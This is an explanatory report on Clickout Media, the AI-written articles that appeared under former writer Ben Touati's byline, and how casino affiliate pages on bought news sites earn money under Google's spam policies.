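# The AI articles under Ben Touati's byline at Clickout Media

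## What Clickout Media is and which websites it is linked to

In July 2026 the journalist Ben Touati said that articles he had not written were appearing under his name on the German edition of Esports Insider, a website about competitive video gaming. He believed AI had produced them. He had lost his work with Clickout Media, a UK-based search marketing company, in March, according to Waugh's *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* (2026) in the British trade publication Press Gazette.

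A byline names the person presented as an article's author. On many news websites, it links to an author profile, a page with the writer's picture, biography and articles. Staff manage both in a content management system, the software they use to write, edit and date articles and assign each one to an author. Anyone with enough access to the system can change the author's name. Aftermath's *The Secretive Company Filling Video Game Sites With Gambling And AI*, a 2026 investigation by a games news outlet, describes the work of Amber Warnock-Estrada, a 21-year-old writer who started at the gaming site GamesHub in July 2025. Each day she had to ask an IT worker for a new password to WordPress, a common content management system. She then wrote the story and headline, found an image and published the article without anyone checking it. She also filled in her own author profile and uploaded her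 own photograph.

The money in this case comes from affiliate commissions, which online casinos pay to websites that send them customers. A page of casino recommendations earns commission only if people find it, and pages on an old, respected site rank more easily in search results than pages on a new one. A company that lives on commissions therefore has a reason to publish on respected sites, whatever those sites were originally about. Critics call this practice parasite SEO, where SEO stands for search engine optimisation, or work meant to make pages rank higher in search results. Google's rules prohibit much of it, and Google can respond by de-indexing a site, which means removing it from search results.

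### The company and its names

Clickout's website describes the company as "a PR and marketing agency specializing in Web3, finance, and tech", according to Waugh's profile, *The SEO parasites buying, exploiting and ultimately killing online newsbrands* (2026). (Web3 is a loose name for online services built on the technology behind cryptocurrencies.) Yang (2025), *ClickOut Media buys Gambling Insider for up to £14 million*, published by the gambling trade title iGB Affiliate, instead calls Clickout "the affiliate". Clients pay an agency to promote them, so it has no particular need to own a newspaper or a games magazine. An affiliate earns money by delivering customers, and it can deliver more of them if it controls more well-ranked pages, so the purchases that reporters attribute to Clickout make sense for an affiliate. The A.V. Club's *The Escapist, other games sites hit with mass layoffs*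 describes a marketing firm's ownership of several journalistic outlets as a conflict of interest in itself.

Clickout Media was still called Finixio when Touati signed his contract in January 2024, and that remains its registered name in Britain. Companies House's *FINIXIO LTD* lists Adam Grunwerg and Sam Miranda as directors since 30 November 2018, the day the company was incorporated. A third director, the finance chief Tony Dhanjal, joined in May 2024. Waugh names Grunwerg and Miranda as the founders, and Companies House records both as persons with significant control, a legal category that covers anyone holding more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes. But several staff members told Waugh that the two no longer had much to do with the business.

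Clickout looks more like a group of related businesses than a single firm, so it would be too simple to treat it as Finixio under a new name. Nobody has published a chart of how the parts fit together. Jobicy's *ClickOut Media*, a job board profile and so a weak source, says the company was founded in 2023 and has its headquarters in Naxxar, Malta. The location fits Touati's impression that many of his managers were in Malta. The same profile describes a platform on which affiliates sort their web traffic by time of day, place, device and language, and advertisers pay only for results, which is a different business from running magazines. Aftermath found that some employees publicly gave their employer as "Clickout" and others as "Clickout Media". Archived web pages showed the two names sharing a logo until April 2025, and Clickout.com later became RevenuePass.

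### What the accounts show

Finixio's turnover in the year to 30 September 2024 was £40m, and Waugh reports that it declared a loss of £3m and so paid no tax. CorpSignals' *Finixio Ltd*, a commercial digest of register data, lists the exact turnover as £40,018,524 and the workforce as 72. The company filed these accounts on 26 September 2025. Press Gazette was still quoting the £40m figure in July 2026, 21 months after the year it covers had ended. That year also ended before most of the purchases of gaming sites that made Clickout known to the general press.

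In the next set of accounts, turnover fell 95 per cent to £1.97m in the year to September 2025, and the loss was £1.7m, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI articles appear under former Esports Insider writer’s byline*. The accounts also state that Finixio ended the employment of all its staff at the end of 2024. Abu-Fadel's article appeared on Media Copilot, a site about AI in the media that drafts such posts with AI and has editors revise them, so its figures are weaker evidence than the filing itself would be.

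If the figures are right, Finixio's accounts cannot cover everything done under the Clickout name. In the same twelve months, Clickout reportedly bought three gaming sites, Adventure Gamers in February 2025, GamesHub in May and The Escapist in June. Three weeks after the financial year closed, Yang reported that Clickout had bought Gambling Insider for between £12m and £14m, at least six times what Finixio had taken in all year. In February and March 2026, more than a year after Finixio had supposedly parted with its last employee, full-time staff at these sites were facing redundancy. Freelances such as Touati, who sent a monthly invoice through the payment platform Deel, would not count as employees of any company, but full-time staff would. If Finixio had no employees, someone else must have been employing them.

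The business had most likely moved, wholly or largely, to other legal entities, perhaps in Malta. A collapse in income is another possible explanation, though it would not account for the purchases. Google penalised Techopedia, one of the group's large sites, in late 2024, and a company that depends on search traffic can lose most of its income that way. Anyone judging Clickout's size or health from the British filings has a record of only one entity up to the end of 2024, and little after that.

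### The websites

Clickout publishes no full list of its sites. One former employee told Waugh that it might own up to 300, and others said it had owned hundreds at one time or another. These estimates come from people who worked in one part of the business and asked Waugh not to name them. Reporters have identified only a small fraction of that many sites.

It is hard to tell which sites Clickout owns partly because of how they were sold. The former owner of a sports site told Waugh that he had dealt in 2024 with an individual who had "little digital footprint", that he was paid quickly and in full, and that he did not know Clickout was the buyer. When the Australian company Creative Hubs Group sold GamesHub, its announcement said only that the new owner was "not a digital media publisher". The publisher Gamurs Group sold The Escapist, a long-running games magazine, to an unnamed "private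 investor", whom Insider Gaming, a games news site, later identified as Clickout. Aftermath obtained messages in which Neil Roarty, an editor at Clickout, told a contributor who had received a reporter's questions, "Don't ever reply to anyone asking about any sites".

Dom Needler, a senior manager at Clickout, said in a talk that the company partners with some websites and owns and operates others. Aftermath found that Clickout's own staff could not always tell which was which. Yang, summarising investigations by the search specialist Timothy Malmros Genach, includes Forbes among the brands whose standing Clickout had exploited. That requires only an agreement to place articles on the site, not a purchase. Among the gaming sites, Aftermath concluded that Clickout owned GamesHub, Videogamer, Esports News UK, Esports.net and two Dutch sites, pu.nl and PlaySense. It described The Escapist and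 Esports Insider only as "linked" to Clickout, based on accounts from former employees.

Of the seven sites that matter most for the rest of this report, She Kicks is the furthest from gaming and gambling. It is the website of Britain's oldest women's football magazine, as Waugh explained in *AI reporters churn out error-strewn stories for football websites* (2026).

| Website | What it was | Reported link to Clickout |
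|---|---|---|
| Techopedia | Technology site | Apparent purchase in 2024 (Waugh) |
| Esports Insider | Trade news on competitive gaming, founded in London in 2016 | Purchase in summer 2024 (Yang); Clickout denies owning it (Abu-Fadel) |
| The Escapist | Games and culture magazine | Purchase from Gamurs Group in June 2025 (Insider Gaming) |
| Videogamer | British games review site, more than 20 years old | Ownership, with control from about October 2025 (Aftermath) |
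| GamesHub | Australian games news site, founded in 2021 | Purchase in May 2025 (Aftermath) |
| She Kicks | Women's football site, online since 2001 | Takeover in 2023 or 2024 (Waugh) |
| Gambling Insider | Trade news for the gambling industry, founded in 2010 | Purchase, date not given, reported in October 2025 (Yang) |

The dates are less certain than they look in a table. Waugh wrote in his March 2026 company profile that Clickout took over She Kicks in 2023 or 2024, but three months later, in his article on the football sites, he wrote that Clickout had bought it "in recent months". Yang asked Clickout to confirm the Gambling Insider deal and printed no answer. The sites' connection to Clickout is much better supported, because for most of them, several people who worked there described it to different reporters.

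The sites also have casino pages in common. Aftermath found lists of the best online casinos in Australia and Ireland on GamesHub, and a guide to betting sites "not on Gamstop" on Videogamer. Gamstop is the British scheme that lets people with a gambling problem block themselves from gambling sites, so such a guide leads to operators the block does not cover. Waugh observed in *Staff journalists sacked and misleadingly replaced with AI writers* (2026) that Clickout's own name seldom appears on the sites, and the games site Kotaku has called the company "peculiarly shy".

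### Who owns Esports Insider

In October 2026, Clickout told Press Gazette that it does not own Esports Insider, the site where Touati's name reappeared. Abu-Fadel, who relays the statement, adds that multiple employees told the publication that Clickout ran the site, and that online material connects the site with both Clickout and Finixio.

The trade press had treated the sale as fact for a year. Yang wrote in October 2025 that Clickout had acquired Esports Insider and the gambling news site CasinoBeats from SBC Media in summer 2024 for an undisclosed sum, and that both had since become affiliate sites. The Esports Radar, an esports business news site, called Clickout the "parent company" of Esports Insider in its report on the events of March 2026, but dated the purchase to 2025 and named the seller as Sport Global. SBC is Sport Global's best-known brand, so the two accounts agree on the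 seller but conflict on the year. The Esports Radar ought to be well informed, because Sam Cooke, who co-founded Esports Insider and was its first editor, now heads the company that owns The Esports Radar. That connection also gives it an interest in how people remember Esports Insider's fall.

After Google penalised Techopedia, a Clickout manager told Touati that the company had "so many assets" and moved him to Esports Insider. This was before August 2025, when the same manager told him about the acquisition of The Escapist. Clickout was therefore assigning writers to Esports Insider by the summer of 2025 at the latest, which is consistent with either purchase date for the site.

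None of these reports reproduces a contract of sale or a domain registration record, and refuting the denial would take such a document. Clickout was also slow to issue the denial. Aftermath asked the company about Esports Insider's ownership during an eight-month investigation and received no response. The Esports Radar asked for a statement in March and had received none when it published. Clickout did answer Press Gazette in July. In the statement Waugh printed, the company defended its use of "AI-assisted content" and did not dispute its connection with the site.

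Clickout's denial that it owned Esports Insider could still be accurate. A sister company might own the site, an outside owner might have had Clickout run it under the sort of partnership that Needler described, or the site might have changed owners again before October. In any of these cases, the employees could also be right that Clickout ran the site.

For the articles under Touati's name, control of the content management system matters more than ownership of the site, and the evidence that Clickout had control is stronger. Waugh reported in June 2026 that Clickout had appealed against Google's penalty on Esports Insider, as one would expect a site's operator to do. Touati says that Clickout cut off his access on 9 March and that he sent it a data protection complaint on 2 June about the first articles he had found. His name then came off those articles, and a company with no control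 over the site could not have removed it. The evidence is thinner for the 28 casino articles that surfaced under his byline in July, after the German site had come back online, because Waugh wrote only that Clickout "appears" to have revived it.

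## What happened to Ben Touati's byline

Touati, who is 48 and lives in Stockholm, taught German and English and worked in customer support before he became a journalist. He also wrote marketing copy, some of it for iGaming, the industry's word for online gambling. His contract with Clickout began in January 2024. He covered AI, cryptocurrencies and general technology for Techopedia, and could mostly choose his own subjects. He told Waugh that the job fulfilled a lifelong dream of working full-time as a journalist and got him out of iGaming, but the articles that appeared under his name in July 2026 were all about online casinos.

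Nearly everything known about the case comes from Touati. Waugh published Touati's account on 9 July 2026 and added an update a week later, and Press Gazette returned to the case in October. Few other former Clickout workers have spoken under their own names, perhaps partly because of non-disclosure agreements. Insider Gaming reported that employees who lost their jobs at The Escapist were believed to have had to sign them to receive severance pay. Nobody has reported whether Clickout asked Touati to sign one.

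### From Techopedia to The Escapist

The manager who moved Touati from Techopedia to Esports Insider explained Google's penalty only as a "keyword issue". Touati knew nothing about esports but plenty about video games. That was enough for the manager, who called him "the nerd in chief". In August 2025 Touati heard about The Escapist, which suited him even better. He wrote about comic books there and got press passes for events.

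Such moves seem to have been normal at Clickout. A former employee who spoke anonymously to Waugh for his March profile of the company also described going "from site to site". A writer who works on several sites in two years may well leave an author profile on each, so Touati's name could have been available on more than one site after he left.

Managers constantly encouraged the writers to use AI for their articles and told them it was "almost impossible to get by without AI these days". Touati says he used it for research and never for finished copy. When Clickout showed its staff a training video on "humanising" AI text, he left it running and paid no attention. His refusal matters because, if he had published AI drafts under his name while he worked there, an AI-written page with his byline might have been one of his old articles. The only evidence for the refusal is his word, though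 nobody at Clickout has publicly disputed it.

### How his work ended

Early in 2026, managers told Touati that they had dropped several freelancers because work was short and AI had "upscaled" everyone's output. A manager then told him he would have to go too, because Google had de-indexed Esports Insider and The Escapist barely made money. The Esports Radar supports the first reason, reporting that Google's penalty led Clickout to begin redundancy proceedings immediately for both freelancers and full-time staff.

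Touati says Clickout revoked his access on 9 March and that he no longer worked for the company from 23 March. Nobody has explained the two-week gap, but a notice period would be the obvious reason. The earlier date matters more for authorship because, by his account, he could not log in to write or change anything from then on.

Waugh uses "fired" in his headline, but in the article he describes Touati as a freelancer whom Clickout made redundant. Redundancy normally applies to employees, and "fired" suggests that Touati did something wrong, whereas the manager's reasons were purely commercial. Touati said he was "employed", although he sent monthly invoices. The confusion is understandable because he worked full-time for one client for two years, but none of these words establishes his legal status, and neither Waugh nor Abu-Fadel reproduces the contract.

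### The five articles of May 2026

On 26 May, eleven weeks after he lost access, Touati checked the site and found articles under his name that he had not written. He counted five in all. Their publication times ran from 5:39 in the morning to some time after six, "day after day after day", until the articles stopped on 29 May.

That last day was a Friday. Waugh does not list the date of each article, but if the site published one a day, the five ran from Monday 25 May to that Friday. In that case, only two existed when Touati first looked, and he must have gone back to see the rest.

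Waugh writes in his opening paragraphs that the articles appeared "in the days after he left", but by Touati's dates, the first of the five appeared about two months after Touati left. Waugh may be referring to earlier articles that he does not mention again, but more likely the opening is just loosely worded. The May dates are more trustworthy because they are specific and fit with the complaint Touati made a few days later.

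It is also unclear which site carried the five articles. Waugh mentions Esports Insider, The Escapist and Clickout's "German operation", and then refers only to "the site". He wrote on 9 July that the articles were still online, and in his update that the German Esports Insider site had come back online on 14 July. If both statements are right, the articles were either on another site or on a German Esports Insider site that went offline after 9 July and returned within five days. Waugh describes the German site as "resurrected", which suggests a longer absence and so favours another site. In that case, Clickout's handling of the articles is evidence that it controlled that other site, and much weaker evidence about Esports Insider.

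Touati filed a claim with Clickout on 2 June under the GDPR, the European data protection law, for misuse of his personal information. Clickout took his name off the five articles, which then reappeared under another writer's name. Waugh does not identify this writer or say whether such a person exists.

Clickout may have changed the name to correct a mistake, because the second writer had produced the articles. Or perhaps no single person wrote them, and the new byline was as false as the old one. In either case, Touati would be right that he was not the author. Clickout could instead have removed his name because that was an easy way to end a complaint, justified or not. But if the company believed Touati had written the articles, it would have had little reason to credit them to somebody else.

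By the time Waugh wrote about the articles, Touati's name was no longer on the live pages. The evidence that it had been there is his testimony, which fits the rest of the story and which Clickout did not deny.

### His evidence that AI wrote them

Touati is a much better witness on whether he wrote the articles than on whether AI wrote them, because he had to infer the latter from what he could see on the pages.

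He pointed to "technical fingerprints", including strange tags that he took to be typical of AI. Waugh does not describe the tags, which could be the topic labels that editors attach to an article or the formatting code behind the text. Code would be better evidence, because text copied from a chatbot can include formatting that a human writer would never type, and a copied link sometimes contains the chatbot's name. But such traces show only that the text passed through a chatbot at some point. They would also be there if a person had written the article and used the chatbot to translate it or tidy it up.

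The publication times are weak evidence of who wrote the articles. Five articles published before working hours on successive days do suggest that a machine published them, but most content management systems let an editor finish an article in the afternoon and schedule it for six the next morning, and editors routinely do this with human work. The times may also not be local. WordPress uses universal time unless someone sets a local time zone, and 5:39 universal time in May is 7:39 in Stockholm, Berlin or Malta, which is early, but some people start work then.

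Touati's remaining argument was the quality of the writing, which he called "lazy, obviously slop", with no real person behind it. As a former German teacher who wrote for the company for two years, he is well placed to judge, but readers cannot check his judgement because Waugh neither quotes the five articles nor says what they were about. Waugh also gives no result from an AI text detector, a program that estimates the likelihood that a machine wrote a text. He had used one before, reporting in February that the detector Pangram had rated work by other writers on Clickout-linked sites as fully AI-generated. The five articles were still online in July, so he could have tested them too.

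Touati's conclusion is plausible mostly because his managers had been urging writers to publish AI text, they had told him that AI was doing the work of the freelancers they had dropped, and the company openly says that it uses AI. AI is therefore the most likely source of unexplained articles at Clickout in May 2026. This is still an inference, whereas his denial that he wrote them is direct testimony.

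### Clickout's reply and the "robot reporter"

Clickout did not respond when Press Gazette approached the company and its executives for an article in June. In July it replied by email that it used "AI-assisted content where appropriate", together with human checks and edits, and that it was continuing to make its "AI agents" more accurate and to improve its human editorial processes.

The reply is about the company's general practice. In the part that Waugh printed, Clickout did not mention Touati and neither admitted nor denied his account. It also did not say who or what wrote the five articles or how his name came to be on them. If the human checks that Clickout mentioned were applied to these articles before they went online, an editor either missed the name of a writer who had left two months earlier or noticed it and let it stand. Otherwise, the articles went online without the checks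 that Clickout described.

Touati described pages of text with his name at the top. No source identifies a program that Clickout set up to pose as him, imitate his style or answer readers in his name. Waugh's headline has a "robot reporter" taking over the byline, and his text calls Touati an "AI ghost", which both suggest that a particular AI system went on working in his place. Waugh's subheading also calls the "ghost" reporter a "tactic", which implies that Clickout did it on purpose, but he cites no internal message or instruction to that effect.

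Other outlets stated the claim with more certainty as they repeated it. IBTimes UK's *Sacked 'Nerd in Chief' Discovers AI Hijacked His Byline* (2026), published four days after Waugh's article, says Touati quickly realised that "AI-powered software had hijacked his name". It blames the software there, but blames the firm in the caption to its AI-generated picture. The difference matters because somebody at a company decides, or neglects to decide, which names its software may use. The headline also puts "Lazy Slop" in quotation marks, as though Touati had used exactly that phrase. Articles like this add no evidence to Waugh's, so a reader who finds the story on several websites is still relying on one man's testimony.

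### The 28 casino articles

In an update on 16 July, Waugh wrote that the German Esports Insider site appeared to have come back online two days earlier. It had 28 articles under Touati's byline, all about casinos. One was headed "Google Pay Casinos 2026 – Die besten Casino Seiten" (the best casino sites), another was about the favourite casinos that take credit cards, and a third was headed "Baccarat Online Casinos 2026 im Test".

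The last of these headlines uses "Im Test", a phrase German magazines put above product reviews, which implies that somebody has tried the casinos. Touati's byline makes it appear that he tried them himself and was recommending places to gamble, in the line of business he had been glad to leave.

The evidence for the byline is stronger here than in May, because Waugh could describe the pages while they still had Touati's name on them. The evidence about who wrote them is weaker, since Waugh's update contains no detector result for the 28 articles, no odd tags and no comment from Touati on their style. Waugh does not state in the update that AI wrote them, though readers naturally assume so because it appears in the middle of an article about AI.

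The only dates Waugh gives for the 28 are last-updated dates, which range from 15 May to 14 July. These are easy to mistake for dates of writing, but web pages commonly record the two separately. The code behind the IBTimes UK article, for instance, has one field for the time of publication and another for the latest modification. Both read 10:30:49 on 13 July because nobody had yet changed the article. An edit would change only the second field. If a site shows readers only that field, an article from 2023 can look new. Pages that recommend casinos are especially likely to be updated this way, since offers change and a headline with "2026" in it needs updating every January.

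Touati saw this problem himself. He told Waugh that all the dates fall after 9 March, and added: "Whenever they were first written, every change happened while I was locked out." That claim goes slightly too far, because a last-updated date records only the most recent change to a page. If he really had no access, the dates show that he did not make the latest change to any of the 28 articles. The only evidence that he did not write them originally is again his own word. In October he made a stronger claim in a statement to Press Gazette, which Abu-Fadel quotes: "I never wrote or touched any of it, and couldn't have". His lack of access supports the "couldn't have" only for work done after 9 March. Waugh's phrase "28 new articles" does not settle when they were written, as it could mean articles that were newly written or articles that had newly appeared under his name.

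The earliest update, on 15 May, came before the likely start of the five articles and well before Touati complained. The latest came on 14 July, six weeks after his complaint and five days after Waugh's first article. So whoever ran the German site showed the public at least one page with his name on it after Clickout had received a formal objection to the use of his name and the trade press had reported it. An oversight would explain the articles in May, but it explains the July update less well, unless different people ran the two sites or nobody had passed the complaint on.

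Waugh introduces the update with the words "in the wake of Press Gazette's reporting". The site returned after the article, but there is no evidence that the article caused its return, and at least one of the pages had been updated two months earlier.

### What October added

According to Abu-Fadel's summary, Press Gazette's October report placed Touati among at least five Esports Insider writers who appeared to have lost jobs or freelance positions, and the site had partly replaced their work with articles by an "ESI Editorial Team". The byline's description says the newsroom uses "automation, data tools, and emerging reporting technologies" for research, monitoring, verification and faster coverage. Pangram rated articles under the byline as 100 per cent AI-generated.

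A collective byline of this kind attributes the text to no real person, so it spares former staff what happened to Touati. It also makes it harder to argue that the 28 casino articles needed his name, since Esports Insider evidently had a way to publish articles without naming an individual.

The Pangram scores are for the "ESI Editorial Team" articles, and Abu-Fadel mentions none for the 28 articles. Her headline and picture caption still call Touati's articles AI-generated, though she warns that detectors give probabilities and cannot prove how anyone produced a text. Her summary omits the five articles from May, so someone who reads only the October account would think the affair began with the casino pages.

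### How a name can stay in the system

None of these reports explains how Touati's name got onto the pages or identifies the software that ran them. WordPress, which Warnock-Estrada used at GamesHub, offers several ways to put a name on a page, but nobody has shown that Clickout used any of them.

WordPress keeps articles and authors in separate database tables. An article's entry contains its headline, text, dates and a number that identifies a user account. The author's name is in the entry for that account. When a reader opens the page, the software looks up the number and displays the name the account has at that moment. An editor can therefore change the text and the byline independently.

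A site can cut off a writer's access without removing the writer's name from the system. An administrator can change the password or reduce the account's rights and leave the account in place. Many sites have good reason to keep it, because they want old articles to keep showing who wrote them. Anyone with sufficient rights can then select the departed writer's name from a menu, for one article or for dozens at once.

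Touati's byline could also have appeared without anyone choosing it for each article. A program that sends articles to WordPress automatically can specify an author's number. If it doesn't, WordPress credits the account the program logs in with. If someone had set up a program with Touati's number before March, it would have kept using that number until somebody changed the setting. Five articles published at about the same early hour on successive days would fit this well, but they would also fit ordinary scheduling.

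The 28 casino articles might have come under Touati's name when an administrator deleted another author's account. WordPress asks at that point whether to delete the author's articles as well or attribute them to another user. If the administrator chose Touati, by mistake or for convenience, all of that author's casino pages would then carry his name. Restoring a site from an old backup could have a similar effect, because it would bring back the authors' names as they were when the backup was made, without any later corrections. That might explain why his name returned along with the German site, provided that somebody then updated the pages, since at least one of them was dated 14 July.

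The site's operator could probably find out which of these happened. By default, WordPress keeps earlier versions of an article's text and records when each was saved and from which account. For the 28 articles, those versions could show whether the text existed before 9 March and whose account it came from. They might not show who attached Touati's name, because WordPress does not save a new version when an editor changes only the author.

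## How casino links on news sites earn money, and how Google's penalties threaten it

The 28 casino pages that appeared under Touati's name in July 2026 are part of a trade that Kristoffer Holten, a Danish search specialist, described on a podcast in 2023. Casinos compete for players and struggle to find enough, so they pay outsiders to send them some. Waugh, who has quoted the interview twice, wrote in March 2026 that Holten was "believed to be linked" to Clickout. By June, Waugh was calling him "Clickout Media's Kristoffer Holten", without explaining the firmer wording. Holten did not answer Press Gazette's request for an interview. His account is good evidence of how the trade works, but weaker evidence of what Clickout earns.

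### From a purchase to a commission

The first step is to buy a site that Google already trusts. Search engines treat a link from one site to another as a sign that the second is worth showing, and an old site may have collected such links for decades. According to Yang, Gambling Insider's domain dates back to 1998 and had 528,000 links from 15,600 other domains. Its former owners started again on a domain with 67 links. Gambling Insider had only about 36,900 visits a month, which is very few for a site that reportedly cost at least £12m. The buyer was presumably paying for the links, which could help future pages on the site rank higher in search results.

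Former staff told Waugh that after buying a site, Clickout let some writers stay on their normal subjects, which the staff believed was meant to preserve the site's reputation. The five articles that Touati found in May seem to have been such coverage. Uebler and Graf (2026), in *„Webseiten kaufen, ausquetschen, veröden lassen“*, an article for the German media magazine Übermedien, report that he found them on The Escapist, a point Waugh had left unclear. They link to archived copies, one of them saved on 26 May, the day Touati first looked. To judge by its web address, that article was about Greece's League of Legends squad for a Nations Cup. It would have earned little by itself, but without gaming news the site would soon have stopped looking like a gaming site.

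The owner then adds casino pages and links to them from the rest of the site. At GamesHub, Aftermath found that somebody had added links to gambling pages to almost all the news articles from before the sale. Chris Button, an Australian technology journalist, found that all his old articles now ended with sections sending readers to casino and betting guides. Such links can bring in a few readers, but they probably matter more for search rankings, because they pass some of the old article's standing with search engines to the casino page.

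If the casino page ranks well, people who search for a casino click on it and then follow its links to an operator. The links usually contain a code that identifies the affiliate who sent the customer. Holten listed three ways affiliates get paid: a fixed fee, a share of the casino's revenue, or a flat fee just for showing a banner. The share can reach 35 per cent of the money gamblers lose.

An affiliate paid a fixed fee has no financial stake in what happens to the customer afterward. With a revenue share, the affiliate earns more when the customer loses more, and stops earning when the customer stops playing. This makes the guides to non-Gamstop casinos especially troubling, because some people who search for them have presumably signed up to Gamstop and now want a way around it. With a revenue share, the affiliate profits from the losses these people had tried to prevent.

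Holten said that his side used the profits to buy more sites, for "up to a few million dollars per acquisition", and turned them into casino and cryptocurrency sites. He claimed that every gambling firm did the same and that his side was just quicker to spend the money.

### What a purchase has to earn

Gambling Insider reportedly cost between £12m and £14m. If an affiliate received a fixed 35 per cent of gamblers' losses, the highest share Holten mentioned, gamblers would have to lose about £34.3m for it to recover the lower price and £40m for the upper. At 25 per cent, they would have to lose £48m to cover even the lower price. These figures exclude wages, software and the cost of sites that fail, and fixed fees would change the calculation.

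At 36,900 visits a month, Gambling Insider would have about 443,000 a year. For the buyer to recover the lower price in a year, those visits would have to produce £34.3m of gambling losses, or about £77 each, including visits from people who only wanted to read trade news. With the 418,000 monthly visits that the search data company Ahrefs estimated for Esports Insider in June 2026, the figure would be about £6.80. The purchase makes sense only if the buyer expected new casino pages to multiply the traffic, or was willing to wait many years to recover its money.

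People in the industry disagreed about whether the purchase was sensible. Simon Vincze of the gambling review site CasinoGuru told Yang that the price was "a bit expensive for a bet on parasitic SEO". He doubted how long the site could stay high in Google's results, which depends heavily on how Google enforces its rules. Alex Kostin, who owns the affiliate business Gambler Media, thought the sale was logical, partly because AI search tools such as ChatGPT are more likely to quote old domains with good links. If he is right, an old site could keep some of its value even as people use ordinary search results less.

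### Google's rules since 2024

Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced spam policies against site reputation abuse, scaled content abuse and expired domain abuse.

Site reputation abuse is Google's name for much of what critics call parasite SEO. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026) gives the current definition, which is publishing third-party content on a host site mainly because of the host's ranking signals, which the host has earned mainly with its own content. The aim is for the third-party content to rank better than it could alone. One of Google's examples is a medical site that hosts an outside advertiser's page about the best casinos.

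Scaled content abuse means publishing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, regardless of who owns the site or whether a person or a machine wrote the pages. Google's spokespeople gave the same sentence about sites linked to Clickout to Aftermath in September 2025 and to Waugh in March 2026. The sentence referred to "publishing content at scale", so Google may have had this policy in mind, but because it was used twice, it may also just be a stock reply.

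Google applies the third policy only to people who buy an expired domain name, one whose owner has let the registration lapse, and reuse it mainly to manipulate rankings. The sites that Clickout reportedly bought, however, were still running, and most still employed journalists.

When Google began to enforce its site reputation policy in May 2024, the main targets were newspapers that rented out space. *Unwelcome hosts* (Yang, 2024) describes how searches for phrases such as "best bingo sites" had been bringing up The Telegraph and The Independent, whose betting pages came from partnerships with large gambling affiliates. The first version of the policy covered outside content only if the publisher had little or no involvement in it, so many publishers hired their own teams to produce the pages. Google ended this exemption in November 2024 by applying the policy to third-party content however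 closely the publisher supervised it (*Updating our site reputation abuse policy*, 2024).

Some publishers found other ways round the rule. Kostin told Yang that The Independent removed the "sponsored" label from its pages and presented them as editorial, and a month after the change its list of bingo sites was still first in the results. He called the policy clumsy and inconsistent.

Affiliates that had been renting space lost money. Better Collective and Catena Media, two listed companies, ended partnerships with publishers and laid off writers. Catena also lowered its financial forecast, but some of its own sites gained traffic as the rented pages fell, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Site Reputation Abuse Update Leads Gaming Affiliate To Reduce Financial Forecast*. The policy therefore gave affiliates a reason to own sites instead of renting space on them. That may have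 encouraged Clickout's purchases of gaming magazines in 2025, but it cannot have been the original reason for buying sites, since Holten was already describing such purchases in 2023.

### Why a bought site is a harder case

Lars Lofgren, an online marketer who has investigated parasite SEO, told Aftermath that the term is harder to apply once a company owns the site. If the company buys a site and changes everything on it, the result may not be parasite SEO in the usual sense. Google's definition depends on the difference between the host's own content and content from outside. That difference is easy to see when a newspaper rents a section to a gambling affiliate, but an affiliate that buys the newspaper can call the casino pages its own content.

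A buyer who adds casino pages to a news site arguably deserves no more leniency than a company that rents a section of one. In both cases the pages benefit from a reputation that someone else's journalists earned, and readers who trust the name are misled in the same way. But every buyer of a website inherits a reputation that somebody else earned, and Google does not object when a new owner improves a site or gradually changes its subject. Waugh quotes Vince Nero, a marketing director at the software company BuzzStream, who draws the line at content that is "clearly manipulative and unrelated to the site's main topic". Casino guides on She Kicks clearly cross that line. Gambling Insider is a harder case because it already covered gambling, though for people who worked in the industry rather than for players.

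Clickout denies that it owns Esports Insider, but owning the site would give Clickout a better defence under Google's site reputation policy. If Clickout supplies the site's casino pages without owning it, those pages come from outside and fit Google's definition of third-party content quite well. Neither arrangement would protect Clickout from the policy on scaled content.

Ownership also affects how much of a site a Google penalty hits. The rented sections of large news sites usually have their own subfolder, such as forbes.com/advisor, and Press Gazette explained in November 2024 that this made it easy for Google to penalise the section without affecting the news. On a site like GamesHub, the casino pages are much harder to separate from the rest because hundreds of old articles link to them. A newspaper publisher also has a good reason to obey Google, because it could lose readers for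 its journalism, while an owner who bought the site for its casino traffic has much less to lose.

### How penalties and appeals work

According to Google's *Manual actions report*, Google imposes a manual penalty, which it calls a manual action, when a human reviewer decides that pages on a site break its spam policies. Google then ranks those pages lower or leaves them out of its results. The penalty can cover a few pages, one section or the whole site. Google notifies the site's owner through Search Console, its free service for people who run websites, but searchers see no sign that anything is missing.

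Google's systems can also lower a site's ranking automatically. An outsider who sees a site's traffic collapse therefore can't be sure that Google has penalised it, unless the owner shares Google's notice or someone inside leaks it. Even when a site has vanished completely from search results, the outsider has to guess which policy it broke.

To get a manual action lifted, the site's owner must fix the problem on every affected page and then send Google a reconsideration request. Fixing only some of the pages does not bring a partial return to search results. The request should explain what was wrong, describe the changes and document the results. Most reviews take several days or weeks. For site reputation abuse, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Policy Manual Actions Next Steps* lists removing the content and redoing it as first-party content among the accepted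 remedies. Redoing the content should be easier for an affiliate that owns the whole site than for a newspaper with a gambling partner.

If the owner hides the pages from search engines, it must still write to Google and explain what it has done. Moving them to another folder on the same site doesn't solve the problem, and Google warns that it may treat the move as an attempt to get round the policy. Moving them to a different established site does clear the first one. A newspaper rarely has a second site to spare, but a company with hundreds could move its casino pages from a penalised site to another. That could violate the policy again on the new site, though someone at Google would have to notice it first.

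Google also advises people who have just bought a penalized site to fix the problems and mention the recent purchase in their reconsideration request. The advice is meant for honest buyers who inherit someone else's spam, but on the sites Clickout reportedly bought, the casino pages appeared after the sale.

### What happened to the penalised sites

GamesHub is the best documented example of a site whose traffic rose and fell quickly after it added casino pages. The site came back in mid-July 2025 with casino pages among the gaming news. In August, Lofgren found that it was ranking better than at any time in at least two years and most of the increase came from casino pages. He told Aftermath he expected a manual penalty if Google caught it. Aftermath asked Google about the site and received a reply on 10 September. By 23 September, its search traffic had fallen by 50 per cent, and it then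 remained stable.

Ahrefs estimated these traffic figures from the positions of pages in search results, not from counts of actual visitors. Google never said that Aftermath's questions caused the fall, although the timing fits. A site that Google had removed completely would have lost nearly all its search traffic, so a stable 50 per cent suggests that Google lowered some pages or that an automatic update affected them. Even after the fall, Aftermath judged that the casino strategy had greatly increased GamesHub's traffic.

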